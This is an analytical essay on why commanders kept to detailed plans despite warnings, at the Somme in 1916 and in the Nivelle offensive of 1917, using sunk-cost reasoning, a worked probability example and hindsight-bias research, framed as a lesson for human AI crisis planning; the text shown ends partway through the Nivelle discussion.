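# Commitment to detailed military plans against contrary evidence, and what it implies for AI crisis planning

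## When keeping to a plan is reasonable and when it is not

Commanders have sometimes gone ahead with elaborate plans after learning that failure was more likely than they had thought. The standard examples are the first day of the Somme, in July 1916, and Operation Market Garden, the Allied airborne attack in the Netherlands in September 1944. A commander can have good reasons to go ahead after a warning. Another possibility, and a common explanation of these two cases, is that the staffs had put so much into the plans that they could no longer take bad news seriously. Either may be true in a given case, and the order to attack alone is not enough to tell which.

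The same problem arises for AI crisis plans, which are made in advance for a short period when AI advances or an AI incident force urgent decisions. If detailed planning makes people ignore new information, perhaps AI crisis planners should write fewer plans, or looser ones. Whether the military record supports that advice depends on why the generals kept to their plans.

### What detail buys and what it costs

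Without detail, units get in each other's way. *Planning*, a U.S. Army article on staff work, describes a rehearsal at Hohenfels, a training area in Germany, for a night attack on an urban objective in a driving rainstorm. A company commander asked for the order of march, and none of the senior officers had thought about it. They put one together and left, and the four company commanders stayed behind to divide up the objective and decide who would shoot where.

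That was one battalion in training. An attack by several divisions adds problems that a group of captains cannot settle after a meeting. Two divisions cannot use the same road at the same hour, and there are never enough trucks, trains or aircraft, so somebody has to draw up a timetable. Allies need a date they can count on before they commit their own troops. Secrecy also requires detailed instructions, because if only a few officers may know the whole plan, everyone else must be able to carry out their part without knowing the reasons for it.

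Detailed railway timetables can move an army quickly, but they cause trouble when someone wants to send it elsewhere. In 1870 Prussia sent thirteen corps toward the French frontier along nine railway lines and, according to HistoryNet, had nearly half a million men in position in 11 days, with their horses and guns. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke had 11,000 trains scheduled at ten-minute intervals, according to the historian Barbara Tuchman, quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), and he refused. In HistoryNet's version, he told the Kaiser that an army sent east would be a disorganized mob with no arrangements for supply, and that the existing arrangements had taken a year of intricate labor.

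Moltke gave two reasons. The year of labor was a *sunk cost*, meaning effort, money, lives or reputation already spent that no later choice can recover, so it was a poor reason to keep to the plan. The disorganized mob was a *switching cost*, a future cost of changing or cancelling a plan, such as lost time, confusion or a broken promise to an ally. A switching cost is a good reason to keep to a plan if the estimate is sound. It is hard to know how sound Moltke's was. General von Staab, who ran the railway division and would have had to redirect the trains, learned of the conversation only after the war.

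Moltke had also helped make the plan hard to change. In 1913 he cancelled Germany's separate plan for a deployment in the east. 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) says this in effect left the country with no way of fighting only Russia. By August 1914 Germany was close to *lock-in*, where people keep a plan whatever the evidence because changing it has become too costly or too hard to consider. Some people aim for lock-in. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who hoped to have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground before opponents challenged the license.

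The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Planning* recommends enough structure for units to cooperate but not so much that they lose flexibility, and leaves the balance to judgment. This advice is sound but too general to help commanders much on the night before an attack. A *stop rule*, a condition set in advance under which commanders must halt or review the plan, is more definite. The U.S. Army manual for air assaults, which are attacks by troops in helicopters, has a section on stop rules, which it calls abort criteria.

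### Four reasons for going ahead after a warning

*Contrary evidence* is information available before or during execution that lowers, by any amount, the chance that a plan will work. It can be as weak as a rumor from a single deserter or as strong as a set of clear aerial photographs. No army could function if it called off an attack for every rumor.

A commander who goes ahead despite contrary evidence may think the source is unreliable. Or he may believe the warning but judge that cancelling would do more harm than a probable failure, because an ally is already attacking in reliance on his promise. The orders may have gone out hours ago, with no way to get a message to the forward companies before they move. Or he may go ahead because of the months of work, the stockpiled shells and the men already dead, which would all seem wasted if he stopped.

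Keeping to a plan is a sunk-cost error only when the reason is what has already been invested in it. Arkes and Blumer state the rule that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions", and people often break it in experiments. *Escalation of commitment* is a broader term that means putting more into a failing course of action after bad news about it. Sunk costs can cause escalation, but so can a stubborn but honest belief that the next push will work.

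The philosopher Ryan Doody offers a usable test in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. A person honors sunk costs if he decides to go on but would have decided to stop had the costs never been sunk, with everything else the same. A general can apply this test by imagining that he has the same troops, trenches and shells but acquired them all at no cost. If he would still attack, he is not honoring sunk costs.

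### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100, in whatever units the commander cares about. A failed one costs 150, and cancelling costs 10. Before any warning he puts the chance of success at 0.7. Writing p for that chance, launching is worth on average

100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

and cancelling is worth −10. The two are equal at p = 0.56, so he should launch above that figure and cancel below it. At 0.7 launching is worth 25, and he prepares to go.

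If a worrying report now comes in, his decision should depend on how much more likely such a report is if the plan will fail than if it will work. Suppose it is three times as likely. The odds of success then fall from 7:3 to 7:9, a chance of about 0.44, and he should cancel. If it is only 1.5 times as likely, the odds fall to 7:4.5, a chance of about 0.61, and he should go. With these stakes, he should cancel if the report is more than about 1.8 times as likely when the plan will fail.

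Next suppose that an ally depends on the attack, so that cancelling costs 60. The threshold drops to 0.36, and launching is right even after the stronger report, although the attack will now probably fail. (Launching is worth about −41, which is bad, but −60 is worse.)

This calculation leaves out past spending because it does not affect the choice. If the preparations cost S, launching is worth 250p − 150 − S and cancelling is worth −10 − S, so S drops out of the comparison. The sunk-cost error is to subtract S from cancelling alone. A commander who has no ally to consider, but wrongly subtracts 50 from the value of cancelling for past preparation, arrives at the same threshold of 0.36 as the commander with the ally and gives the same order on the same evidence. An observer therefore cannot tell from the order alone which commander reasoned correctly.

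Weak reports can also add up. Two independent reports, each 1.5 times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will succeed, lower the chance of success from 0.7 to about 0.51. That is below 0.56, so he should cancel. A staff that weighs each report separately against the original 0.7, finds it too weak and sets it aside will go ahead, even if nobody on the staff cares about sunk costs.

### Is past spending always irrelevant?

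Some economists and philosophers doubt that sunk costs should always be ignored. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to them is often rational because sunk costs can provide information, reputation matters, or time and money are limited. The sum can include these reasons without changing its form. A reputation for keeping promises is a future good, and losing it is a switching cost. If the budget is nearly gone, the alternatives are worse than they were. The post *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* addresses information by treating past costs as a stand-in for earlier estimates of value, which may have rested on better evidence than anyone has now. An officer who inherits an expensive plan therefore has some reason to think its makers knew something he doesn't, and should account for that in the 0.7.

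Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an argument by the philosopher Thomas Kelly that is harder to accommodate. Kelly thinks that people may reasonably want others' sacrifices not to have been in vain, so that a later success gives value to earlier losses. If so, success is worth more, say 120 instead of 100, and the threshold falls from 0.56 to about 0.52. The commander who faces a chance of 0.44 should still cancel, because a failed attack gives no value to the earlier losses and adds more deaths.

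Doody's own defense rests on a different reason, which is that people want to be able to tell a flattering story about their past choices, partly so that others will trust them as teammates. Doody holds that acting on this wish can be reasonable if no stronger reason counts against it. In war, the harm to the soldiers who carry out the plan is usually a stronger reason than the general's wish for a flattering story.

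### Hindsight and famous failures

In the worked example, the conclusion depended on whether the report was three times as likely if the plan was failing as if it was not, or only 1.5 times. This ratio is the hardest number to estimate for a real battle, because the historian knows how the battle ended. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened.

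The founding experiments on hindsight date from 1975. In one of them, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, students in Israel read a short passage about the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read no ending, while others read a final sentence giving one of four possible endings, true or false. Students without an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among students without an ending. Across all the stories, students rated an ending 10.8 percentage points more likely on average when they believed it had happened.

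Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff then asked new students to guess how others who did not know the ending had answered, which is roughly what a historian does. The distortion shrank only slightly, to 8.7 points.

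Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. The commander who launched after the weaker report had a 0.61 chance of success and was right to launch. A reader who knows that the attack failed, and who doubles the odds of failure, would put his chance of success at 0.44, the same as after the stronger report, and would wrongly conclude that he should not have launched.

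The doubling is only an illustration, since the size of the effect is disputed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed, including a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians by Seda and colleagues (2025), also titled *Hindsight Bias*. It found no clear difference and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Still, Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the bias, in settings from courtrooms to medical diagnosis, and it would be surprising if the bias did not exist at all.

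Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. An experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* also suggests that reconstruction could help. Participants judged events both with and without hindsight. Two weeks later, those who had judged without hindsight last gave the true outcome a 54% chance, compared with 63% among those who had judged with hindsight last.

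Studying only famous failures misleads even a reader with no hindsight bias. Suppose that 70 of 100 attacks succeed, and that a weak warning precedes 18 of the 30 failures (60%) and 28 of the 70 successes (40%). A historian who reads only about the failures finds a neglected warning in most of them and concludes that the commanders should have listened. But 28 of the 46 attacks with a warning succeeded, and the historian misses these because few people write books about them.

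Political scientists know that choosing cases by their outcome can distort conclusions. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three respected studies that had done this, using cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, examined intelligence successes alongside failures and stressed the importance of warnings precise enough to act on and leaders ready to heed them. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, however, calls for reconsidering the rule against choosing cases by outcome. A famous failure can show how a warning got lost or why a general overrode it, but not how often generals are right to override warnings.

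### Five questions for every case

The Somme, Market Garden and the later cases, military and civil, all face the same five questions:

1. What contrary evidence existed?
2. Who had it, and when?
3. How strong did it look at the time?
4. What change was still possible?
5. Why did nobody make that change?

Asking how strong the evidence looked at the time guards against hindsight. The answer has to come, as far as possible, from papers written before the outcome rather than from memoirs. Asking what change was still possible shows how disruptive a switch would have been and how many hours remained. The reason for not changing is the hardest to establish, because a commander with an ally to protect and a commander who cannot bear to waste his preparations give the same order. Only a record of what people argued at the time can distinguish the two motives, and for some battles no such record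 survives.

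## The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916

A good part of the planning record for the Somme survives. General Sir Douglas Haig commanded the British army in France, and General Sir Henry Rawlinson's Fourth Army made the main attack. Both men kept diaries, and in the spring of 1916 they argued about the plan in writing. On 1 July thirteen British divisions, each with about 12,000 infantry, attacked German trenches in northern France alongside a smaller French force. By nightfall the British had 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead, and had gained almost nothing on the northern half of their front.

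### The promise to France

In December 1915 the Allied commanders met at Chantilly and agreed that France, Britain, Russia and Italy would all attack at about the same time in 1916. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, told Haig that month to cooperate as closely as possible with the French, but said no Allied general could give him orders. According to *Haig versus Rawlinson* (2006), a military study of the battle, Haig would have preferred to attack near Ypres in Belgium, close to the Channel ports. Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, wanted a joint attack on both sides of the river Somme, and Haig gave way. The site had few advantages other than being where the British and French armies met.

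On 21 February 1916 the Germans attacked Verdun, and Joffre had to send divisions there that he had meant for the Somme. In March Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the French armies in the north, was still proposing to use 42 French divisions, but only six attacked on 1 July. The British now had the main role, and they needed to attack before Verdun exhausted the French. In late May Haig and Joffre settled on 1 July. They later brought the date forward to 29 June, but Haig moved it back to 1 July after heavy rain.

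### Depth against weight of shell

Rawlinson's firm ideas about trench attacks came from Neuve Chapelle in March 1915, where he led a corps (a group of divisions) under Haig. The British concentrated their guns on a single German line only 2,000 yards long, cut the barbed wire and wrecked much of the trench, and Rawlinson's men took their objectives within four hours. Haig wanted to push on and send cavalry through, but the next stage failed, and the battle ended after three days with 7,500 casualties in Rawlinson's corps alone. Rawlinson told Kitchener that the losses would have been a quarter as large if the army had not tried to do too much. His alternative, which he called "bite and hold", was to take a piece of the German line, dig in quickly, and let the Germans lose men trying to retake it.

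He applied this to the Somme in his plan of 3 April 1916, which proposed an attack on a front of about 20,000 yards. *Haig versus Rawlinson* puts the planned depth at between 1,000 and 2,000 yards. Even this cautious plan underestimated the work the guns would have to do. Farrell-Vinay's *Lethal Dialectic* (2024), a study of British battle planning, found that Rawlinson had measured his front roughly in a straight line. The trenches wound so much that they ran for over 25,000 yards.

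Haig thought the plan timid. He wanted to advance deeper on the first day and to take Montauban, a village near the junction with the French. Rawlinson wrote in his diary on 14 April that Haig would like to do it all in one rush, which involved considerable risks. On 18 April Rawlinson doubted that he had enough guns to take Montauban. The next day he sent Haig several pages of objections, but he ended with two possible approaches instead of a firm recommendation, and in mid-May Haig chose the deeper attack. In turn, he gave up the surprise bombardment of five or six hours he had wanted and accepted Rawlinson's long one.

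If the guns can fire a total weight of shell W at an area of length F and depth D, each square yard receives W/(F × D). Haig doubled D, the distance to the first objective, without finding more guns, so he halved the weight of shell on each square yard.

A longer bombardment could make up some of the difference. Farrell-Vinay gives figures for every ten yards of trench. At Neuve Chapelle the planners allowed 0.8 six-inch shells and 3.1 of the smaller 4.5-inch shells, all within half an hour. For the Somme they allowed 18.3 and 74.9 over five days. That is more than twenty times as many shells spread over 240 times as long, so the fire in any given hour was about a tenth as heavy. Men in a good shelter can sit out slow shelling, and at night they can repair wire. (These totals are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Haig versus Rawlinson* that no bombardment on the Somme before 14 July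 matched the weight of Neuve Chapelle. The two calculations may not count the same trenches, or the same stretch of time.)

Haig's aims kept growing in June while the French share of the attack shrank. On 17 June Joffre asked him to advance to Bapaume, a town well behind the third German line, and on 21 June Haig made it an objective. His intelligence staff thought that the Germans had 32 battalions facing the Fourth Army and could bring up 65 more within a week, but the staff had found only about half of the German reserve divisions. The corps commanders did not change their plans to account for Bapaume and kept working from a map of nearer objectives that Rawlinson's chief of staff had drawn in March.

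### The bombardment

The guns opened fire on 24 June. Rawlinson had planned five days of shelling, and the postponement stretched it to seven. The British fired about 1.5 million shells, more than in the whole first year of the war. British factories had raised output at the expense of quality, and estimates of the share of duds run as high as 30 percent. The field guns had very little high explosive and fired mostly shrapnel, which scatters metal balls in the air. Shrapnel can cut wire if the gunner sets the fuse exactly right, but it cannot harm men underground, and the Germans had dug shelters 20 to 30 feet deep that each held 25 men.

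The Fourth Army also had to silence the German artillery with counter-battery fire. It assigned 128 medium guns to this task, along with 40 older guns that had a reputation for inaccuracy. On 1 July the Germans still had 598 field guns and 246 heavier guns ready to fire, five for every British gun assigned to counter-battery fire. Smoke would have helped to hide the infantry, as it had at the Battle of Loos in September 1915, but Rawlinson's artillery plan left its use to local commanders.

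### What the generals knew by 30 June

The first contrary evidence came in March and April, when the British learned that the Germans were digging very deep shelters under their front trenches. The planners became less optimistic for a time. They could not yet know whether a week of shelling would break the shelters or block their entrances.

In the last week of June, infantry patrols could crawl out at night to inspect the German wire, and raiding parties could find out whether anyone was alive behind it. Gunners knew how much they depended on these checks. Unofficial artillery notes among the Australian general John Monash's June 1916 papers (Australian War Memorial, *Sir John Monash, Personal Files Book 13*) recommend sending patrols to inspect the wire beforehand and report how the cutting is going. They also warn that guns will seldom cut wire that the observers cannot see.

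The worst reports came from VIII Corps, on the left of the Fourth Army, opposite the villages of Beaumont-Hamel and Serre. Raiders from the Newfoundland Regiment could not get through the wire one night, and the next night they met a garrison ready to fight. The corps commander, Lieutenant-General Aylmer Hunter-Weston, remained cheerful. An officer of his 31st Division recalled that Hunter-Weston told everyone the wire had been blown away, although the men could see it standing. The officer gave this account after the war, when he knew how the attack had turned out.

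Haig wrote in his diary on 30 June that the wire had never been so well cut, nor the artillery preparation so thorough. He had seen all the corps commanders and found them full of confidence. His one doubt concerned VIII Corps, which had not fought in France before and had not managed a single successful raid. Haig therefore knew about the failed raids, but he took them as a sign that the corps was inexperienced. They were also a sign that the Germans opposite were alive and behind their wire, and he does not seem to have given that much weight.

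Rawlinson knew more. *Haig versus Rawlinson*, following the historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson, concludes that the evidence available to him by 30 June showed that many German guns were still in action and a considerable proportion of the dugouts were intact. But most reports on the barbed wire were encouraging, and his intelligence staff overestimated the damage to the trenches. In his diary on 30 June, he was fairly confident of success after heavy fighting and did not expect a German collapse.

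Infantry could cross no man's land, the open ground between the two front lines, only if the guns had cut the wire, trapped or killed the garrison and silenced the German artillery. Failure at any one of these could stop the attack, so good news about the wire did little to offset bad news about the dugouts and the German guns. Taken together, the evidence pointed to heavy losses for the army as a whole, though hardly to disaster everywhere. The outlook was much worse for VIII Corps, where it was in doubt whether even the wire had been cut.

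Some of the evidence may not have reached the staff who planned the infantry attack. Farrell-Vinay found that in the 4th Division, part of VIII Corps, the artillery commander's files contain daily intelligence summaries with interviews of prisoners, while the infantry planners' files contain far less. If a prisoner said that his dugout was undamaged, those planners needed to know, because it meant danger for the infantry. These are the surviving papers of only one division, so they prove little about the army as a whole.

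Junior officers also had a reason to keep quiet. In May Rawlinson's headquarters had issued the Fourth Army's *Tactical Notes*, which warned that criticism of superiors and their orders "will rebound on the heads of the critics". We don't know how many reports officers softened because of this warning. Rawlinson had already been displeased with Walter Congreve of XIII Corps on 6 April for anticipating too many difficulties. Twelve days later, as he considered the shortage of guns for Montauban, he was beginning to agree with Congreve.

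### What could still change

In April Haig could have switched to a smaller attack without giving up much except his hopes, since hardly anyone had written detailed orders yet. His instructions of 16 May included something close to a stop rule, under which the guns would keep firing until officers were satisfied that they had destroyed the obstacles. This rule was not kept as a condition for launching the infantry, and by the end of May the attack had a date. According to the official historian, James Edmonds, whom Farrell-Vinay cites, Haig had wanted the assault to wait until the German defenses were sufficiently destroyed, but later said that it should wait only until his own armies were strong, trained and supplied.

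The army's Field Service Regulations instructed officers to avoid anything conditional in their orders, which discouraged stop rules. The Fourth Army made an exception in late June, when it issued several "orders conditional on a breakthrough". Other instructions covered stopping at the first objectives if the infantry met heavy resistance. But all of these applied after the infantry had left their trenches. No commander had orders to hold his men back if patrols reported uncut wire on the night before the attack.

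The postponement from 29 June to 1 July shows that the attack could be delayed at a very late stage. Changing the infantry's orders took longer. Farrell-Vinay cites an estimate that a divisional order needed at least 36 hours to reach a platoon commander. The attack began at 7:30 a.m. on 1 July, so Rawlinson would have had to send any new instructions by about 7:30 p.m. on 29 June. After that, he could realistically only postpone, cancel or go ahead.

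A second postponement would have caused serious problems. The French were attacking at the same time, the infantry were crowded into trenches under German shellfire, and the guns would have needed still more shells. Holding back only VIII Corps, where the evidence for delay was strongest, would have avoided some of these problems. But VIII Corps was to protect the left flank of the whole attack, and without it the next corps would have advanced with German guns on its open side. The choice was difficult, and I know of no sign that Haig or Rawlinson seriously considered it.

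### Results by sector

Farrell-Vinay argues that the plans for the Somme were late and that the Fourth Army's own plan was too vague to build on, which is nearly the opposite of the battle's reputation for over-planning. Corps and divisions wrote only 15 percent of their planning documents by the end of April, another 9 percent in May, and the rest in June, including 81 divisional documents in the last week. The Fourth Army's operation order of 14 June, the basis for an attack by five corps, was two pages long.

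The corps differed greatly in how much they wrote, so it is possible to compare their plans with their results.

| Sector | British divisions | Casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montauban (XIII Corps) | 18th and 30th | 6,126 | Took all objectives |
| Mametz (XV Corps) | 7th | 3,380 | Took the village |
| La Boisselle (III Corps) | 34th | 6,380 | Short advance south of the village |
| Ovillers (III Corps) | 8th | 5,121 | Held nothing |
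| Beaumont-Hamel (VIII Corps) | 29th | 5,240 | Held nothing |

VIII Corps had the most elaborate plan, which ran to 93 pages and included instructions for each battalion. One of the corps's brigadiers, H. C. Rees, complained in 1929 that the plan tried to cover everything and that his staff had needed three days to condense it. Farrell-Vinay thinks a competent officer could have worked from it, and that its more serious fault was poor coordination between artillery and infantry. In one phase of the 4th Division's attack, the infantry were to advance while their artillery was shelling a position 1,000 yards ahead of them.

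III Corps still had a two-page order on 20 June, and it did about as badly. XIII Corps did best. It published its plan late, but Farrell-Vinay found timetables only in that corps's plans. If too much detail had caused the disaster, III Corps should have done better and XIII Corps worse.

Differences in artillery and ground match the results more closely. At Montauban, French heavy guns helped the British, and the bombardment had put much of the German artillery out of action. The Germans there had few deep dugouts behind their first trench. At Mametz, the right of the attack had only 100 to 200 yards to cross, and the infantry followed a creeping barrage, shellfire that moved forward ahead of them. At Ovillers, they had to cross 750 yards with German machine guns on three sides. The French, who had also planned in detail, had far more heavy guns for the length of their front and more experienced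 gunners. They overran the German first position south of the river and lost 1,590 men. Because the successful troops had both better artillery support and weaker defenses in front of them, the comparison cannot show how much each mattered, but neither has much to do with the length of a plan.

Rigidity did more harm once the attack had started. At Beaumont-Hamel the divisional commander took white flares for a signal that his leading troops had broken through, and sent in more battalions. The army had discussed flares at a conference in May without deciding what they would mean. About 800 Newfoundlanders went forward, and 68 answered the roll call the next day. Farther south the 36th (Ulster) Division broke into the German position, but no cavalry came. The orders for a breakthrough did not explain how to confirm one and tell the cavalry. In both places the commanders needed better information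 more than a looser plan.

### Two weeks later

From 2 to 13 July Rawlinson's corps made a series of separate attacks and suffered another 25,000 casualties. He then planned a different kind of attack for 14 July. He had two-thirds as many guns as on 1 July, but according to *Haig versus Rawlinson* they had only one-eighteenth as much trench to hit, which meant twelve times as many guns per yard. To avoid crossing up to 1,500 yards of open ground in daylight, he planned to assemble the infantry in no man's land during the night and attack at dawn.

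Haig objected strongly because he thought the troops and their staffs were too inexperienced to form up two divisions in the dark. This time Rawlinson had the firm support of his corps commanders and held to his plan, and his men overran the German front line. But he had learned only part of the lesson, because he also told three cavalry divisions to break out toward a line that the army did not reach until 15 September, and they failed to do so.

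Within two weeks, in the middle of a battle, Rawlinson changed the depth of the attack, the concentration of the guns and the hour of the assault. This counts against the idea that the generals were unable to change their plans. Rawlinson had wanted the first two changes in April, and the difference was mainly that he now insisted on them.

### The case for Haig

Prior and Wilson blame the commanders, Haig for asking more of the artillery than it could do and Rawlinson for giving up a sound method he only half believed in. Gary Sheffield and William Philpott judge the offensive less harshly. Sheffield stresses that Haig had to fight alongside the French with an army that was still learning, and calls the plan an unhappy compromise between Haig and Rawlinson. Philpott treats the Somme as a joint Allied battle that wore down the German army over five months. His view has some support, since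 the German commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, halted his attacks at Verdun on 11 July under pressure from both the Somme and a Russian offensive.

But a good reason to attack on the Somme does not justify attacking to that depth with that many guns. The website Weapons and Warfare defends the depth itself, describing Haig as preparing for several degrees of success so that the army would not miss an early chance and then have to attack the same positions after German reinforcements arrived. This aim was sensible, and holding cavalry ready for a breakthrough was a way to pursue it with fairly little downside. But spreading the bombardment over twice the depth made the first step less likely to succeed, and every later step depended on the first.

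### Sunk costs or an obligation?

In *Military Stalemate and the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, Biggs (2026) argues that sunk costs helped keep the First World War deadlocked. Commanders who had lost men and ground in one place wanted a success there to justify the losses. Biggs also calls the trenches a literal sunk cost, since each side kept improving them until attacking looked hopeless. He would have preferred the Allies to hold the Western Front with few losses and look for an advantage elsewhere.

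Biggs does not discuss the Somme, and his argument fits it poorly. The labor spent digging a trench is a sunk cost, but a general is right to consider the protection the trench still gives. Nor could the Allies count on holding the front without heavy losses, as the French were finding out at Verdun. Doody's test also suggests that sunk costs did not drive the attack. If the British had acquired their guns, camps and shells on the Somme for free, Haig would still have had a promise to keep and an ally in trouble in June 1916, and he would almost certainly have attacked. In the exchanges that Farrell-Vinay traces, Haig bases his case on the terrain, the wishes of the French and the chance of a German collapse.

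One part of Biggs's account does seem to fit Haig in June, which is that people who have invested in a course of action tend to overestimate its chance of success. Haig's objectives grew as his preparations advanced, but he also had fresh reasons for optimism, including Russian victories in the east and the mistaken estimate of German reserves. We cannot tell from the diaries how much of his confidence came from his investment in the plan and how much from these other reasons.

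The obligation to France explains why Haig attacked, where, and roughly when, but not the shortage of guns for counter-battery fire or the choice of objectives deeper behind the German front, which he was already pressing on Rawlinson in April. France needed an attack that drew German troops away from Verdun, and a shallower one with twice the weight of shell might have done that with fewer casualties.

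The obligation also weakened as the battle went on, since Verdun was a weaker reason to continue after 11 July. The *Werther Report*, a commentary on the sunk cost fallacy, concentrates on Haig's decision to continue after the first day's losses. He kept attacking until November, by which time he had far more to justify. Escalation of commitment is therefore a more plausible explanation for those months than for the morning of 1 July. But Haig also believed he was wearing the German army down, and that belief alone could have kept him attacking.

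## The Nivelle offensive, April 1917

General Robert Nivelle took command of the French armies on the Western Front in December 1916, a month after the Battle of the Somme ended. He told the French government that he would not fight another Somme, and he said he could break through the German lines in two days. He also promised to decide within 48 hours whether to continue, which was close to the stop rule that Haig and Rawlinson had lacked. His armies attacked on 16 April 1917 and failed to break through, but they kept attacking until 9 May.

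### A method that had worked at Verdun

Nivelle's confidence came from two successes at Verdun. In October 1916 his troops retook Fort Douaumont, and in December they attacked again on a ten-kilometer front. They took 11,000 prisoners and 115 guns in four days in the second attack, according to Terraine's *The Aftermath of Nivelle*. His guns shelled the whole depth of the German position, including the batteries at the back. The infantry then followed a creeping barrage closely enough to reach the trenches before the garrison could climb out of its shelters.

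The barrage required precise timing. The French historian Benoit Chenu, in *23 avril 1917*, points out that only three divisions retook Douaumont, so the gunners could fit the barrage closely to their movements. In April Nivelle wanted to do the same with about ten times as many divisions. The front was 40 kilometers long, four times the length of the December front, and the objectives were several times deeper, so the guns had perhaps ten times as much ground to cover. Only a third of his 2,300 heavy guns were modern. The rest fired slowly, which stretched the bombardment to nine days and gave the Germans ample time to bring up reinforcements.

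According to 1914-1918-online, Nivelle had commanded an army for only a few months when Aristide Briand's government promoted him, mainly for political reasons. Theatrum Belli's *22 mars 1924* quotes the navy minister, Admiral Lacaze, calling him "a hothouse plant that grew too fast". The other candidates were politically awkward. Left-wing ministers would not accept Édouard de Castelnau, an openly Catholic general, and Foch had just lost his command because of the Somme.

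### What changed before the attack

The original plan was for the British and French to attack both sides of a large bulge in the German front between Arras and the Aisne. In February and March 1917 the Germans withdrew from the bulge, moving back as much as 40 kilometers to the Hindenburg Line, a fortified position they had just built. Chenu estimates that the shorter front freed about fifteen German divisions. Early in March General Louis Franchet d'Espèrey, who commanded the northern French armies, saw signs of the withdrawal and asked to attack at once. Nivelle did not want to disturb the main plan, so he allowed him little more than local attacks.

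The main French attack was planned against the Chemin des Dames, a ridge above the Aisne. German strength there rose from 8 divisions in January to 40 in April, according to the local history site Chemin des Dames. On 4 April, a German raid captured orders for part of the offensive. The French government site Chemins de mémoire says the Germans strengthened their positions as a result. Nivelle learned of the capture before the attack but did not change the plan.

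The Tsar abdicated on 15 March, and the Allies could no longer count on a Russian offensive that spring. On 6 April the United States declared war on Germany, which gave France a reason to wait for American troops.

Nivelle could answer each of these points. The withdrawal had released French divisions as well as German ones, and the Germans still held the Chemin des Dames. If Russia was collapsing, France should attack before the German divisions in the east came west. The Germans would almost certainly have noticed the preparations even without the captured orders. None of these answers is foolish, but four independent warnings, each only 1.5 times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will succeed, would lower a 0.7 chance of success to about 0.32. The real warnings overlapped, since the withdrawal supplied some of the extra German divisions, so they justified a smaller reduction than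 this, but a considerably larger one than any single warning would.

Several people with access to the plan had reached the same view. General Alfred Micheler, who commanded the group of armies making the main attack, warned Nivelle in late March that the Germans had deepened their defenses and now had spare reserves. General Philippe Pétain, who commanded the neighboring group, thought the army could take the first German positions but lacked the means to go much farther. Hubert Lyautey, the war minister, had wanted to replace Nivelle almost as soon as he heard the plan, but Briand refused. *This Day In History* adds that Briand badly needed a victory to restore confidence in his leadership. Lyautey resigned on 14 March, and the government fell three days later. Paul Painlevé, the war minister in Alexandre Ribot's new government, also had doubts about the offensive.

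### The Compiègne meeting, 6 April

Chenu argues that these changes of minister delayed a meeting that the government should have held long before. A letter to Ribot from Adolphe Messimy, a former war minister then serving at the front, finally prompted it. Messimy passed on doubts that came largely from Micheler. The day after the letter, 6 April, President Raymond Poincaré, Ribot, Painlevé and other ministers met Nivelle and his four army-group commanders on the presidential train at Compiègne.

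French governments kept no minutes of their cabinet or defense councils during the war, so our knowledge of the discussion comes from participants, most of whom had reputations to defend by the time they published. Painlevé argued that the German withdrawal, the revolution in Russia and American entry had changed the situation and that France could afford to wait. Pétain repeated that the army was not capable of a breakthrough. Micheler seems to have spoken less firmly than he had in private. Franchet d'Espèrey and Castelnau were lukewarm, but neither insisted on cancelling the offensive.

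Nivelle then offered to resign because neither the government nor his own generals supported him. The ministers had been discussing whether the plan still made sense, but now they had to decide whether to lose a commander-in-chief on the eve of his offensive, when their government was 17 days old. If they accepted his resignation, they would also have had to explain it to the British, who in February had agreed to put Haig under Nivelle's direction for this operation despite their own generals' protests. British guns had been firing at Arras since 4 April to prepare an attack meant to draw German reserves away from the French.

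The ministers urged Nivelle to stay, and he did. They let the offensive go ahead on the understanding that he would stop it if it had not broken through within about 48 hours.

The ministers learned nothing new about the chance of success from Nivelle's offer to resign. It only gave them more to lose by cancelling, as the ally did in the earlier worked example. Some of that loss would have been real, because the British would have attacked alone three days later. The rest was mostly embarrassment for the ministers, and they should have given that very little weight against the lives of the infantry.

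The French could still have chosen a smaller attack, as Pétain's views suggested. Bad weather later delayed the offensive until 16 April, which left ten days to prepare the change. A smaller attack would also have kept most of the promise to the British. Nivelle's offer to resign made this option harder to discuss, because he had staked his command on a breakthrough.

### What the 48-hour limit said

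The time limit was sensible. An attack that relies on speed has its best chance before the enemy's reserves arrive, and after two days Nivelle would be fighting the kind of slow battle he had promised to avoid. The weakness was that he had not promised to stop when the time ran out. In the wording Chenu quotes, Nivelle said that after 48 hours at most he would be able to decide whether there was reason to continue. He added that persisting in such circumstances was the worst thing to do, and that he would not restart the Battle of the Somme under any pretext.

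Nivelle's literal promise was only that he would decide whether to stop, but the ministers could easily hear it as a promise to stop.

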